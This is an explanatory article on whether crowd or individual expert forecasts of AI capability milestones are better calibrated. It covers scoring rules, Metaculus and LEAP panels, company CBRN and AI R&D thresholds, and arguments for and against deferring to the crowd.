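# Crowd forecasts and individual expert forecasts of AI capability milestones: which is better calibrated, and when to depart from the crowd

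## What is compared, and how calibration is measured

Forecasts of AI progress give a date or a probability for a milestone, which is a defined level of AI capability. Examples include a score on a programming benchmark, the automation of AI research, and the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies use such forecasts when they plan safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, lists input from expert forecasters among the grounds for choosing which dangers to track. An individual forecast comes from one person, often a specialist. A crowd forecast, or aggregate, combines many people's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The two often disagree, so people choosing between them need to know which is better calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events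 they give a 70% chance occur.

A question from the AI 2025 survey shows how hard calibration is to judge. AI Digest, an AI explainer site, ran the survey at the turn of 2025 to collect forecasts for the coming year. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, would report a model at the level "High" by the end of 2025 on its own scale for the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did report such a model. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the survey's organisers, counted the forecast as an underestimate.

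Taken alone, the outcome is weak evidence against the respondents. A calibrated forecaster who gives ten events a 30% chance each should see about three of them happen, and this may have been one of the three. A single result separates two forecasters only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. "Yes" favours someone who said 60% over the survey's median of 30% by only two to one, but it favours the median over someone who said 1% by thirty to one. The forecasting platform Metaculus carried the same item, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), where the forecast was 40% at one point, with nine forecasters taking part. The outcome favours that forecast over the survey's median by four to three.

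The respondents' written reasons are more informative than the 30% figure. According to Epoch AI, many doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. That belief turned out to be wrong, whether or not 30% was a sensible estimate.

### How crowds combine their answers

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and forecast, as the company explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. The crowd forecast it displays, the community prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. Metaculus excludes bots from it by default and hides it when a question opens, so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest. In the platform's own example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the middle forecaster withdraws, it drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. With only nine forecasters, the community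 prediction on the CBRN question could plausibly move in the same way.

For questions with a numerical answer, people submit probability distributions, and Metaculus averages these instead of taking a median. Until November 2024 it also maintained a more elaborate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted each user by past performance and corrected their biases. It was only slightly more accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, with a Brier score (an error measure, explained below) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction.

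The AI 2025 survey was a one-off, and its headline figures are unweighted medians of the responses to each item. It drew 421 people, mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they were not a representative sample. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths of those had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Early and late respondents also had different information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and the organisers updated the reference scores on the form several weeks after launch.

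Standing panels go back to the same people. The largest one on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. The launch white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. At launch the experts numbered 339:

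- 76 computer scientists, of whom 41 were professors
- 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia
- 68 economists
- 119 people working on AI policy

LEAP also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the Institute reweights to match the US population. Not everyone answers every round. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the second round, in August and September 2025.

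LEAP publishes a separate median for each group, so readers can compare experts with generalists on identically worded questions. It can also track changes of mind, as when the Institute revisited a first-round question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A shift in a panel's median mostly reflects people revising their views, whereas a shift on an open platform may only reflect a change in who participated.

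Some LEAP answers are not probabilities, though, so they cannot be used to check calibration. For one item on the speed of AI progress, panellists predicted what share of the panel would pick each of several scenarios in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would pick the fastest scenario. That prediction is compatible with almost any probability that the fastest scenario wins the vote. The Institute reworded its report in November 2025 after readers objected to looser phrasing of this result.

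### Experts, superforecasters and modellers

Domain experts work or publish in the field they forecast, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, and they need no special knowledge of machine learning or virology. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included both groups, with 169 participants. It later scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups were equally accurate overall.

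Modellers are people who build an explicit account of how AI progress works and publish the forecast that follows from it. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031 for artificial general intelligence at the time Epoch AI cites. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it will take several decades. Epoch AI attributes much of that gap to one disagreement about how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about the remaining distance to general AI. Two modellers can make the same correct forecast of next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive.

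The groups overlap with each other and with the crowd. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third among the 421 respondents to the AI 2025 survey, and the experienced forecaster Peter Wildeford came fourteenth. The survey median they might be compared with includes their own answers.

### Calibration, accuracy and scoring rules

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. About 70% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve "No", so a person who answered 30% to every one would be almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would be useless. Accuracy also requires distinguishing the questions that will resolve "Yes" from those that will not, and scoring rules reward both this ability and calibration.

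The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to "Yes" on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower Brier score is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and always saying 30% when 30% of the questions resolve "Yes" scores 0.21. It is easier to score well on a set full of near-certain "No" answers, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

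The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened:

$$\text{log score} = \ln P(\text{outcome})$$

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For yes-or-no questions it is at most zero, and higher is better. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, while their Brier penalties are nearly the same (0.98 and 1.00). For questions about catastrophic capabilities, where many people give probabilities in the low single digits, the choice between the two scores can change how forecasters rank.

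Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under that rule, a forecaster asked for the chance of rolling a six scores better on average by saying 5% than by saying the true 17%.

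Metaculus ranks people by the peer score, the average gap between a forecaster's log score and those of the $M$ others on the question, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{peer score} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\ln p - \ln p_j\right) = 100\left(\ln p - \ln \text{GM}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, each $p_j$ is the probability another forecaster gave to it, and GM is the geometric mean of the $p_j$. A score above zero means the forecaster did better than average. Because everyone faces the same questions, the peer score adjusts for difficulty, which the Brier score cannot do.

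The table applies all three rules to two invented forecasters. Ruth states the base rate of 40% every time. Omar tries to discriminate.

| Question | Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Ruth's Brier | Omar's Brier | Ruth's log | Omar's log | Omar's peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.92 | −0.22 | +69 |
| 2 | No | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.51 | −0.11 | +41 |
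| 3 | No | 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.51 | −0.22 | +29 |
| 4 | Yes | 40% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.92 | −1.20 | −29 |
| 5 | No | 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.51 | −0.22 | +29 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.67 | −0.40 | +28 |

With only two people, Ruth's peer scores are Omar's with the sign reversed. Omar scores much higher overall, but Ruth is better calibrated because she said 40% on every question and two of the five events happened. Question 4 is a smaller example of the same problem as the CBRN question. Omar said 30% and the event happened, so anyone who looked at that row alone would wrongly pick Ruth as the better forecaster. Metaculus also warns its users against reading much into a single question.

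An identity makes the trade-off exact. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group $k$ holds $n_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, and let $\bar o_k$ be the share of those events that happened and $\bar o$ the share overall. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar o_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The first term is calibration error, the second is credit for discrimination, and the third depends only on the questions. Ruth gets 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Omar gets 0.124 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.124, which is better than Ruth's score because his credit for discrimination is larger than his calibration error. With one or two forecasts in each group, most of that calibration error is luck, and a usable estimate needs dozens of forecasts at each probability level.

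The peer score gives medians a built-in advantage, which matters when comparing a crowd with an individual. In the earlier example, three forecasters gave probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%. If the event happens, the geometric mean of their probabilities is about 46%, and the median of 60% earns a peer score of +27. If it does not happen, the median and geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to that outcome are both 40%, so the median scores zero and can't do worse than the members' average in either case. According to Metaculus, the community prediction's long-run average peer score is 12.9, which corresponds to putting roughly 14% more probability on the outcome than the geometric mean of the other forecasters. Part of that lead comes from the median's built-in advantage, and part comes from information.

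Metaculus also averages scores over the whole life of a question, counting each forecast for as long as it stands. A crowd that updates every week can therefore outscore an expert who published one number in January, even if the expert's forecast was better that day. A fair comparison scores both forecasts at the same moment, as Metaculus's spot score does.

### Checking intervals

Many AI questions have numerical answers, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Forecasters often answer these with an 80% interval, a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of their intervals will contain the true value over many questions. A lower share means the intervals were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident, while a higher share means they were too wide and the forecaster was underconfident.

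Small samples make the count unreliable. Over ten questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving 80% intervals will score six hits or fewer about one time in eight, and all ten about one time in nine. Over a hundred questions, the typical deviation shrinks to four percentage points. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey could give optional 80% intervals, and the share containing the answer ranged from 58% on AI company revenue to 87% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. More than a hundred people gave a valid interval on each question, but revenue's unexpected rise affected all the revenue forecasts at once, so they are closer to one observation than to a hundred. Related questions can overlap in the same way, and in one of its tournaments Metaculus gave some questions less weight because their outcomes were likely to be correlated.

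Hit rates have the base-rate problem too. A forecaster can reach 80% by giving extremely wide ranges four times out of five and an extremely narrow one the fifth time. The log score penalizes this when people submit a full distribution, because it then uses the probability density at the answer. If two forecasters each spread their probability evenly over a range that contains the truth, and one range is twice as wide, the forecaster with the wider range has half the density at the answer and scores 0.69 lower.

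### Milestones for AI research

Benchmark results are the easiest milestones to score. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, with scores scaled so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of human experts. But a benchmark can change before forecasts about it are scored. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, were changed in July 2025, halfway through the year that survey respondents were forecasting.

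METR's time horizon is meant to measure AI progress on a single scale. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate. A 50% time horizon of eight hours means the AI completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The same model's 80% horizon is much shorter, so a forecast has to specify the success rate.

Full automation of AI research is the hardest of these milestones to define. In 2025 Anthropic defined a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one, AI R&D-5, as a dramatic acceleration in the scaling of AI. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a single threshold that can be met in either of two ways. The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers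 at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, the threshold year brings an 81-fold gain. The words "or expects" are awkward for forecasters because Anthropic can declare the milestone met based on its own forecast.

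### Milestones for CBRN weapons

Forecasting questions about CBRN risk mostly use the thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, because nobody can ethically run the decisive test. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping novices make known weapons and creating new ones.

| Threshold | Who the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
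| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering process unaided |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining CBRN weapons, and deploying them |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Substantially better weapons development, for example through novel designs |
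| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (2026) | As for CBRN-3 | Chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (2026) | A well-resourced team | Creating and deploying a new weapon without one of the few hundred top specialists it would otherwise need |

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI changed the scale before the AI 2025 survey's questions had resolved. Respondents had answered using the 2023 version, which graded four categories, including CBRN, from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and narrowed the CBRN category to biological and chemical capabilities,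 according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The 2023 version also rated a model High if it let an expert develop a novel threat, but the later version no longer includes this criterion at High.

Anthropic's labels have also changed. The company introduced CBRN-4 in March 2025, then dropped both CBRN threshold names when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its reports on individual models call the successors CB-1 and CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic reworded the upper threshold in May 2026 in terms of replacing world-leading specialists and called the change a clarification. A question written in 2025 about "CBRN-4" therefore has no exact counterpart in the current policy, and whoever resolves it will have to decide whether the novel-weapons threshold is close enough.

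A company can also treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold without having shown that it has. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to do this whenever it could not demonstrate that a model was safely below the threshold. OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking ability in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), tightening controls on its Astra model because it could not rule out the Critical level. A forecaster who considers only what models can do will tend to expect such declarations later than they happen, because companies make them partly out of uncertainty.

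## The case for relying on the crowd

Someone who wants a probability for one of these milestones can study the question alone, find a good forecaster to follow, or average everybody's answers. Averaging takes the least work. It is also mathematically guaranteed to do at least as well as the typical member of the crowd, and crowds have a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. Philosophers have also argued that a person who disagrees with equally capable people should move towards their view. How far these arguments apply to AI depends mostly on whether the people in the crowd make different mistakes or the same ones.

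### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose $n$ people give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ for an event, and let $o$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Write $\bar p$ for the average forecast. Each person's error is the sum of their distance from the average and the average's distance from the outcome:

$$p_i - o = (p_i - \bar p) + (\bar p - o)$$

Now square both sides and average over the $n$ people. The cross term vanishes, because distances from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging gives

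$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the crowd's average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Variance is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average individual squared error, and it is smaller whenever the forecasters disagree. This holds even if the forecasters are unskilled or their forecasts aren't independent.

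If three forecasters give probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50% for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.517. The crowd's forecast, the average of 30%, has a squared error of 0.490. This is lower than the mean error by 0.027, the variance of the three forecasts. The gain is small because the forecasts are much closer to each other than to the outcome.

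The guarantee covers the mean, but most published AI forecasts are medians. If three forecasters give 5%, 10% and 90% to an event that happens, the median's squared error is 0.81, which is worse than the forecasters' average of 0.57. The mean forecast of 35% has a squared error of 0.42. However, one careless or mischievous forecaster barely moves the median.

In the first example, the person who said 50% beat the crowd easily. According to the identity, the crowd beats a given member exactly when that member's lead over the average member is smaller than the spread. On a single question, somebody usually has a large lead. Over many questions, members' average leads shrink because few people are closest to the truth every time, while disagreement helps the crowd on every question. Suppose a second event also happens, and the people who said 10% and 50% swap places. Each of them now averages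 0.53 over the two questions, while the crowd still averages 0.49, the same as the person who said 30% both times. A crowd can therefore finish ahead of most of its members without giving the best answer to any question, although someone whose lead is reliably larger than the spread will still beat it.

### Why it is hard to pick the best forecaster

To benefit from such a person, we have to identify them before the questions resolve, and track records are noisier than they look. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a calculation for a 50-question tournament between a perfect forecaster and one whose forecasts are moderately noisy. The noisy forecaster wins 24% of the time. With hundreds of entrants instead of two, luck is even more likely to have helped the winner.

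Real tournaments look similar. In spring 2026, ten of Metaculus's Pro forecasters, whom it picks for their track records, answered 99 questions in a contest against bots. The top Pro averaged a peer score of 25.3 (95% confidence interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the lowest-placed Pro averaged 18.6 (10.5 to 26.6). The two intervals overlap widely, even after 99 questions.

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, found that small groups of forecasters with good records never clearly beat the full crowd. It covered 1,033 yes-or-no questions that had each drawn at least 50 forecasters. For each question, it recomputed the community prediction using only the 5 to 30 users with the best earlier reputation scores. The top five did worse than everybody else combined, and so did the larger groups on questions with more than 200 forecasters. Dropping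 the 5 to 30 users with the worst reputations made the crowd slightly less accurate, possibly because most users with low scores were newcomers.

The test favours big crowds in one respect, because it scored forecasts over the whole life of a question and a small group's answers become outdated between updates. The reputation score is also an imperfect measure of skill, since it partly reflects participation. One commenter on the analysis cited a 2014 paper by Mannes that compared selected and full crowds across 90 data sets and found the selected crowds slightly better.

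Another contest provides stronger support for selecting forecasters. The blog Isegoria quotes the organiser's results for 508 entrants, 12 of them superforecasters. The average of all the entrants' forecasts scored better than 84% of the individuals, exactly matching the median superforecaster. A more elaborate method of combining all the forecasts reached only the 85th percentile, while the average of the 12 superforecasters' forecasts reached the 97th.

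Adding weak forecasters can also make a crowd's forecast worse. Metaculus ranked the bots in its spring tournament on one set of questions, then used another set to compare teams of the top-ranked bots with its team of Pros. The best bot alone trailed the Pros by 4.5 points per question, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2. Beyond ten bots, performance fell until it levelled off at around 50. The identity explains this pattern because a weak bot raises the mean individual error and, if its mistakes resemble the others', adds little spread to compensate. The evidence therefore supports averaging several good forecasters more strongly than averaging everyone available, and it supports both more strongly than following one person.

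### The crowd's general record

The community prediction's average peer score of 12.9 is very good by the standards of the site's users. Metaculus reported in October 2025 that the community prediction had ranked in the top ten on the global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. The Pros' much higher scores from spring 2026 are not comparable with this average because they came from a contest in which most of the opponents were bots.

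Prediction markets also produce crowd forecasts, with prices in place of medians, and they are similarly hard to beat. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that compares AI systems with superforecasters, includes questions on which forecasters can see a market price. According to *The copier line* (2026), 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark (about five in six) scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it.

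Such results justify a strong default of relying on the crowd for readers without special knowledge. But they come from questions on elections, economics, sport and many other topics, most of which resolve within months. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more direct test because it included questions about AI.

### The argument from disagreement between equals

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that even a good forecaster who thinks the crowd is wrong should usually adopt its view. Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of trees and have told each other every consideration they can think of. Adam is 80% confident that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider, Oliver, knows only these two numbers and that the pair are equally reliable. His best estimate is the average, 60%, and over thousands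 of such trees, averaging would give him a lower expected error than leaning towards either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows, so they should also say 60%.

Adam's 80% already reflects the leaves, which he has seen and Oliver has not. If he moves to 60% and then edges back up because of the leaves, he counts them twice. Lewis extends the argument to larger groups by comparing people to poor thermometers. If the thermometers' errors are independent, the average of 100 readings has about a tenth of the typical error of a single reading.

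Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, makes the case with two weather forecasters who have equally good Brier scores and the same data. One gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%. Each would have said beforehand that, if they disagreed, either of them was equally likely to be at fault, even knowing that their own reasoning would feel convincing. That feeling is therefore no evidence that the other forecaster made the mistake.

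Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people should not favour their own answers over those of someone they consider an equally good judge. In his example, two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about who won. If one of them is 70% confident of being right in every disagreement, she will eventually conclude that she is the better judge without having checked any results. Because that conclusion is absurd, she should have been only 50% confident each time.

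None of these arguments requires people to defer to whatever others believe. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. They should take both answers about equally seriously. If one of them had said $450, more than the whole bill, the other could safely dismiss it, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. But Christensen says a person can't use the disputed reasoning itself to blame the other for the disagreement. Specialists who know more deserve more than equal weight, and Lewis compares consulting one's own opinion alongside theirs to checking an atomic clock against a sundial.

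Lewis expects people to look for exceptions, and he sets a demanding test for them. Showing that experts are biased or have forecast badly is not enough, because the critic may be just as biased and have no forecasting record. Someone with important new evidence should publish it and see whether the experts change their views. If they barely do, the evidence was probably weaker than it seemed. Lewis also doubts that successful contrarians can identify the questions on which they are right and the experts are wrong. In his experience, they are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not. This is an impression rather than a count, and how much weight to give one's own view depends on evidence specific to the question.

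Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a well-known objection to the view that peers deserve equal weight. Many capable philosophers reject that view, so anyone who accepts it seems obliged to become less confident in it. Lewis admits that he has no satisfying answer and exempts modesty from its own rule. The problem is less serious in forecasting, because anyone can test whether deferring to others or forecasting independently produces the lower error.

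A more practical difficulty is deciding who counts as a peer. Elga observes that people on opposite sides of a political dispute usually disagree about many connected matters, so each has some reason to think the other less reliable on the next one. The same is true of disputes about AI timelines. A modeller who thinks that most survey respondents misread benchmark scores will not regard them as peers on when AI research will be automated. But Elga accepts that if 99 peers have reached a different answer, one's own should count for very little, provided they reached theirs independently.

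### How many independent forecasters a crowd contains

Suppose each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $r$. For a yes-or-no question, "error" here means the distance from the probability that all the available evidence would justify, since luck in the outcome affects everyone alike. The variance of the average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + (n-1)r\right)$$

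With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent forecasters would be as accurate as the actual crowd:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

If the errors of the AI 2025 survey's 421 respondents had a correlation of 0.3, the respondents would count as about 3.3 independent people (421/127). The 0.3 is hypothetical, but the table shows how quickly even a modest correlation removes the benefit of having many respondents.

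| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 58 forecasters | 421 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 | 421 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the crowd grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches a limit of $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 58 people to 421 barely raises it, and ten people with independent errors would have an effective number about three times that of all 421. A narrow spread of answers doesn't show that the crowd is accurate, because a mistake that everyone shares doesn't affect the spread.

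Even with correlated errors, the crowd is much more accurate than a typical member. Averaging 3.3 effective forecasters removes about 70% of the error variance, so the formula gives an ordinary respondent no reason to ignore the survey's median. The correlation matters more for a specialist with different information or a different method, because that person is disagreeing with the equivalent of about three people instead of 421.

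Forecasters' errors on AI questions are likely to be correlated. Forecasters follow the same company announcements and benchmark charts, so a misleading result pushes most of them in the same direction. They also tend to know one another, and most of the AI 2025 respondents came through the newsletter and X posts, whose readers see the same arguments and often the same estimates.

Visible medians also link forecasts to one another, because forecasters can copy them. Williams, of Metaculus, acknowledges that a user who always copied the community prediction would get a high accuracy score, though hiding the prediction when questions open makes this harder. A pure copier increases the number of forecasters without adding any information. Partial copying can distort the average itself. Lewis adds a third person, Charlie, who independently puts the chance that the tree is an oak at 40%. The average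 of the three original opinions is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, and Charlie averages her revised number with Adam's 80% and his own 40%, he gets 60%, because Adam's opinion is counted one and a half times.

A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated the effect with people guessing a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight, although individual guesses were most accurate at about 78% deference. Lewis recommends that people publish their independent impression, which is based only on their own evidence, and privately use their all-things-considered forecast, which also takes other people's views into account. Surveys and platforms rarely collect the two separately, so their medians mix both kinds of answer.

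AI models are a newer source of shared error. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes AI systems approaching the accuracy of the community prediction by May 2026, though Metaculus's Pros were still well ahead. In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. People now have good reason to consult these models before forecasting, and most will consult one of a few. Each person's forecast may improve while the crowd gains less, because one model's mistake can enter hundreds of forecasts. Some bot makers already plan for this. The best-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament took the median of several models' forecasts and included Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with the rest.

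### Extremizing

Correlation also determines whether a crowd forecast should be used as it stands or pushed further from 50%, an adjustment called extremizing. A common method raises the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a}$$

Suppose an event starts at even odds, and three forecasters each hold a separate piece of evidence that favours "Yes" by seven to three. Each correctly says 70%, so the average is also 70%. But somebody who held all three pieces would multiply the odds, get 343 to 27, and say 93%. The average is too low because each forecast leaves out the evidence the other two forecasters hold. Extremizing with $a = 3$ raises the average to 93% and lowers the expected Brier score from 0.119 to 0.068.

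Now suppose that all three have read the same article and have no other information. They share one piece of evidence, so 70% is correct and 93% is overconfident. Extremizing raises the expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.262, which is worse than forecasting 50%. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so deciding whether to extremize requires knowing where the forecasters got their information.

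Some evidence from general questions favours extremizing. The Metaculus Prediction weighted users by their records and extremized their forecasts, and in the Metaculus employee's analysis it mostly beat the community prediction. The employee credits part of its success to extremizing, but the comparison can't separate that from the weighting, and the lead on the 2021 questions was tiny. On AI questions, so much of the evidence is public and widely read that extremizing has less scattered information to recover and a greater risk of exaggerating a shared opinion.

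For rare events, 50% may also be the wrong point to extremize away from. Suppose a dangerous capability has a base rate of 5%, and three forecasters with separate evidence each raise their forecast to 20%. Someone with all three pieces of evidence would forecast about 85%, but extremizing away from 50% with $a = 1.5$ lowers the forecast from 20% to about 11%. The same adjustment would have lowered the AI 2025 survey's 30% forecast on the OpenAI CBRN question to 22%, further from what happened.

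## Reasons of evidence for departing from the crowd

Someone who thinks a crowd is wrong about an AI milestone usually has one of five reasons. They may know something the other forecasters don't, or read the milestone's definition differently. A new model may have come out since most people forecast, the question may have attracted only a few forecasters, or most of the crowd may share a mistake. Any of these can justify a different forecast, though usually one closer to the crowd's than the person first had in mind.

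### The argument against automatic deference

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the kind of modesty that Lewis defends. He accepts that people should hesitate to second-guess share prices, because traders who spot an error can profit by correcting it. Many other institutions have no such mechanism, so their conclusions can stay wrong even when an outsider can see why. How much to defer to a group therefore depends on how it reaches its opinion, and a forecasting question with nine participants deserves much less deference than the price of a heavily traded share.

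Yudkowsky also objects that strict modesty discards what people know about their own methods and results. People who follow it place themselves in a broad class, such as "people who think they reason well", and assume that they are only as reliable as the class as a whole. If a third of the people who believe they are awake were dreaming, someone awake who followed this rule would put their chance of being awake at 67%, even though they can notice differences between being awake and dreaming. Defenders of modesty answer that a crank would also claim to have special evidence. Yudkowsky replies that people can misuse any rule of reasoning, so the existence of cranks is no reason for a careful person to ignore evidence.

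He does defer to particular people after he has seen them turn out right. He once spent about two months on a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't recover). His colleague Anna Salamon heard his reasons and still advised him to improvise a lesson with volunteers instead. After the script failed, he became reluctant to overrule her. He had the stronger reputation for teaching this kind of material at the time, so anyone who went by reputation would have trusted the wrong person.

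In a reply to readers of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis argues that Yudkowsky's position holds only if experts go wrong reasonably often and outsiders can tell when. He doubts both. He also finds the successes in Yudkowsky's book unconvincing, because one, a criticism of the Bank of Japan, came from a recognised authority and the other was a medical treatment tried on a single person. Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that sloppy thinkers will find a broken institution every time they look for one. A forecaster who rejects a particular crowd forecast therefore needs a reason that concerns the question itself, because a general belief that crowds make mistakes is a poor one.

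### Information the crowd lacks

Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance that a company will announce this year that its model has crossed a danger threshold. An employee sees an internal test result that is three times as likely if the announcement is coming as it is if there won't be one. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio of the evidence. To combine it with the crowd's forecast, the employee converts 30% into odds, multiplies by the ratio, and converts back:

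$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times 3=\frac{9}{7}, \qquad p=\frac{9}{9+7}\approx 56\%$$

The calculation assumes that the crowd's 30% doesn't already reflect the test result. If the result has leaked and everyone has taken it into account, multiplying the odds by three counts it twice, and the right answer is still 30%. An employee who thinks there is an even chance that the crowd already knows should say about 43%, halfway between 30% and 56%.

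As with extremizing, we can't tell from the forecast alone which case applies. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that no single way of combining probabilities is best without an assumption about how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Forecasters' written reasons could show which case applies, and *Tell Me Why* (2025) argues for collecting them alongside probabilities because they can reveal where forecasters' information overlaps.

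A crowd forecast may not fully reflect a piece of evidence even if some forecasters have mentioned it. Suppose 40 people in a crowd of 100 know about the test result and say 56%, while the other 60 don't and say 30%. The median is 30%, the same as if nobody knew, and the mean is about 40%, which is still too low. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that averages generally give shared information its proper weight but give private information too little. A reader who has checked the evidence can therefore have good grounds for saying 56%, even though 40 people in the crowd already said the same.

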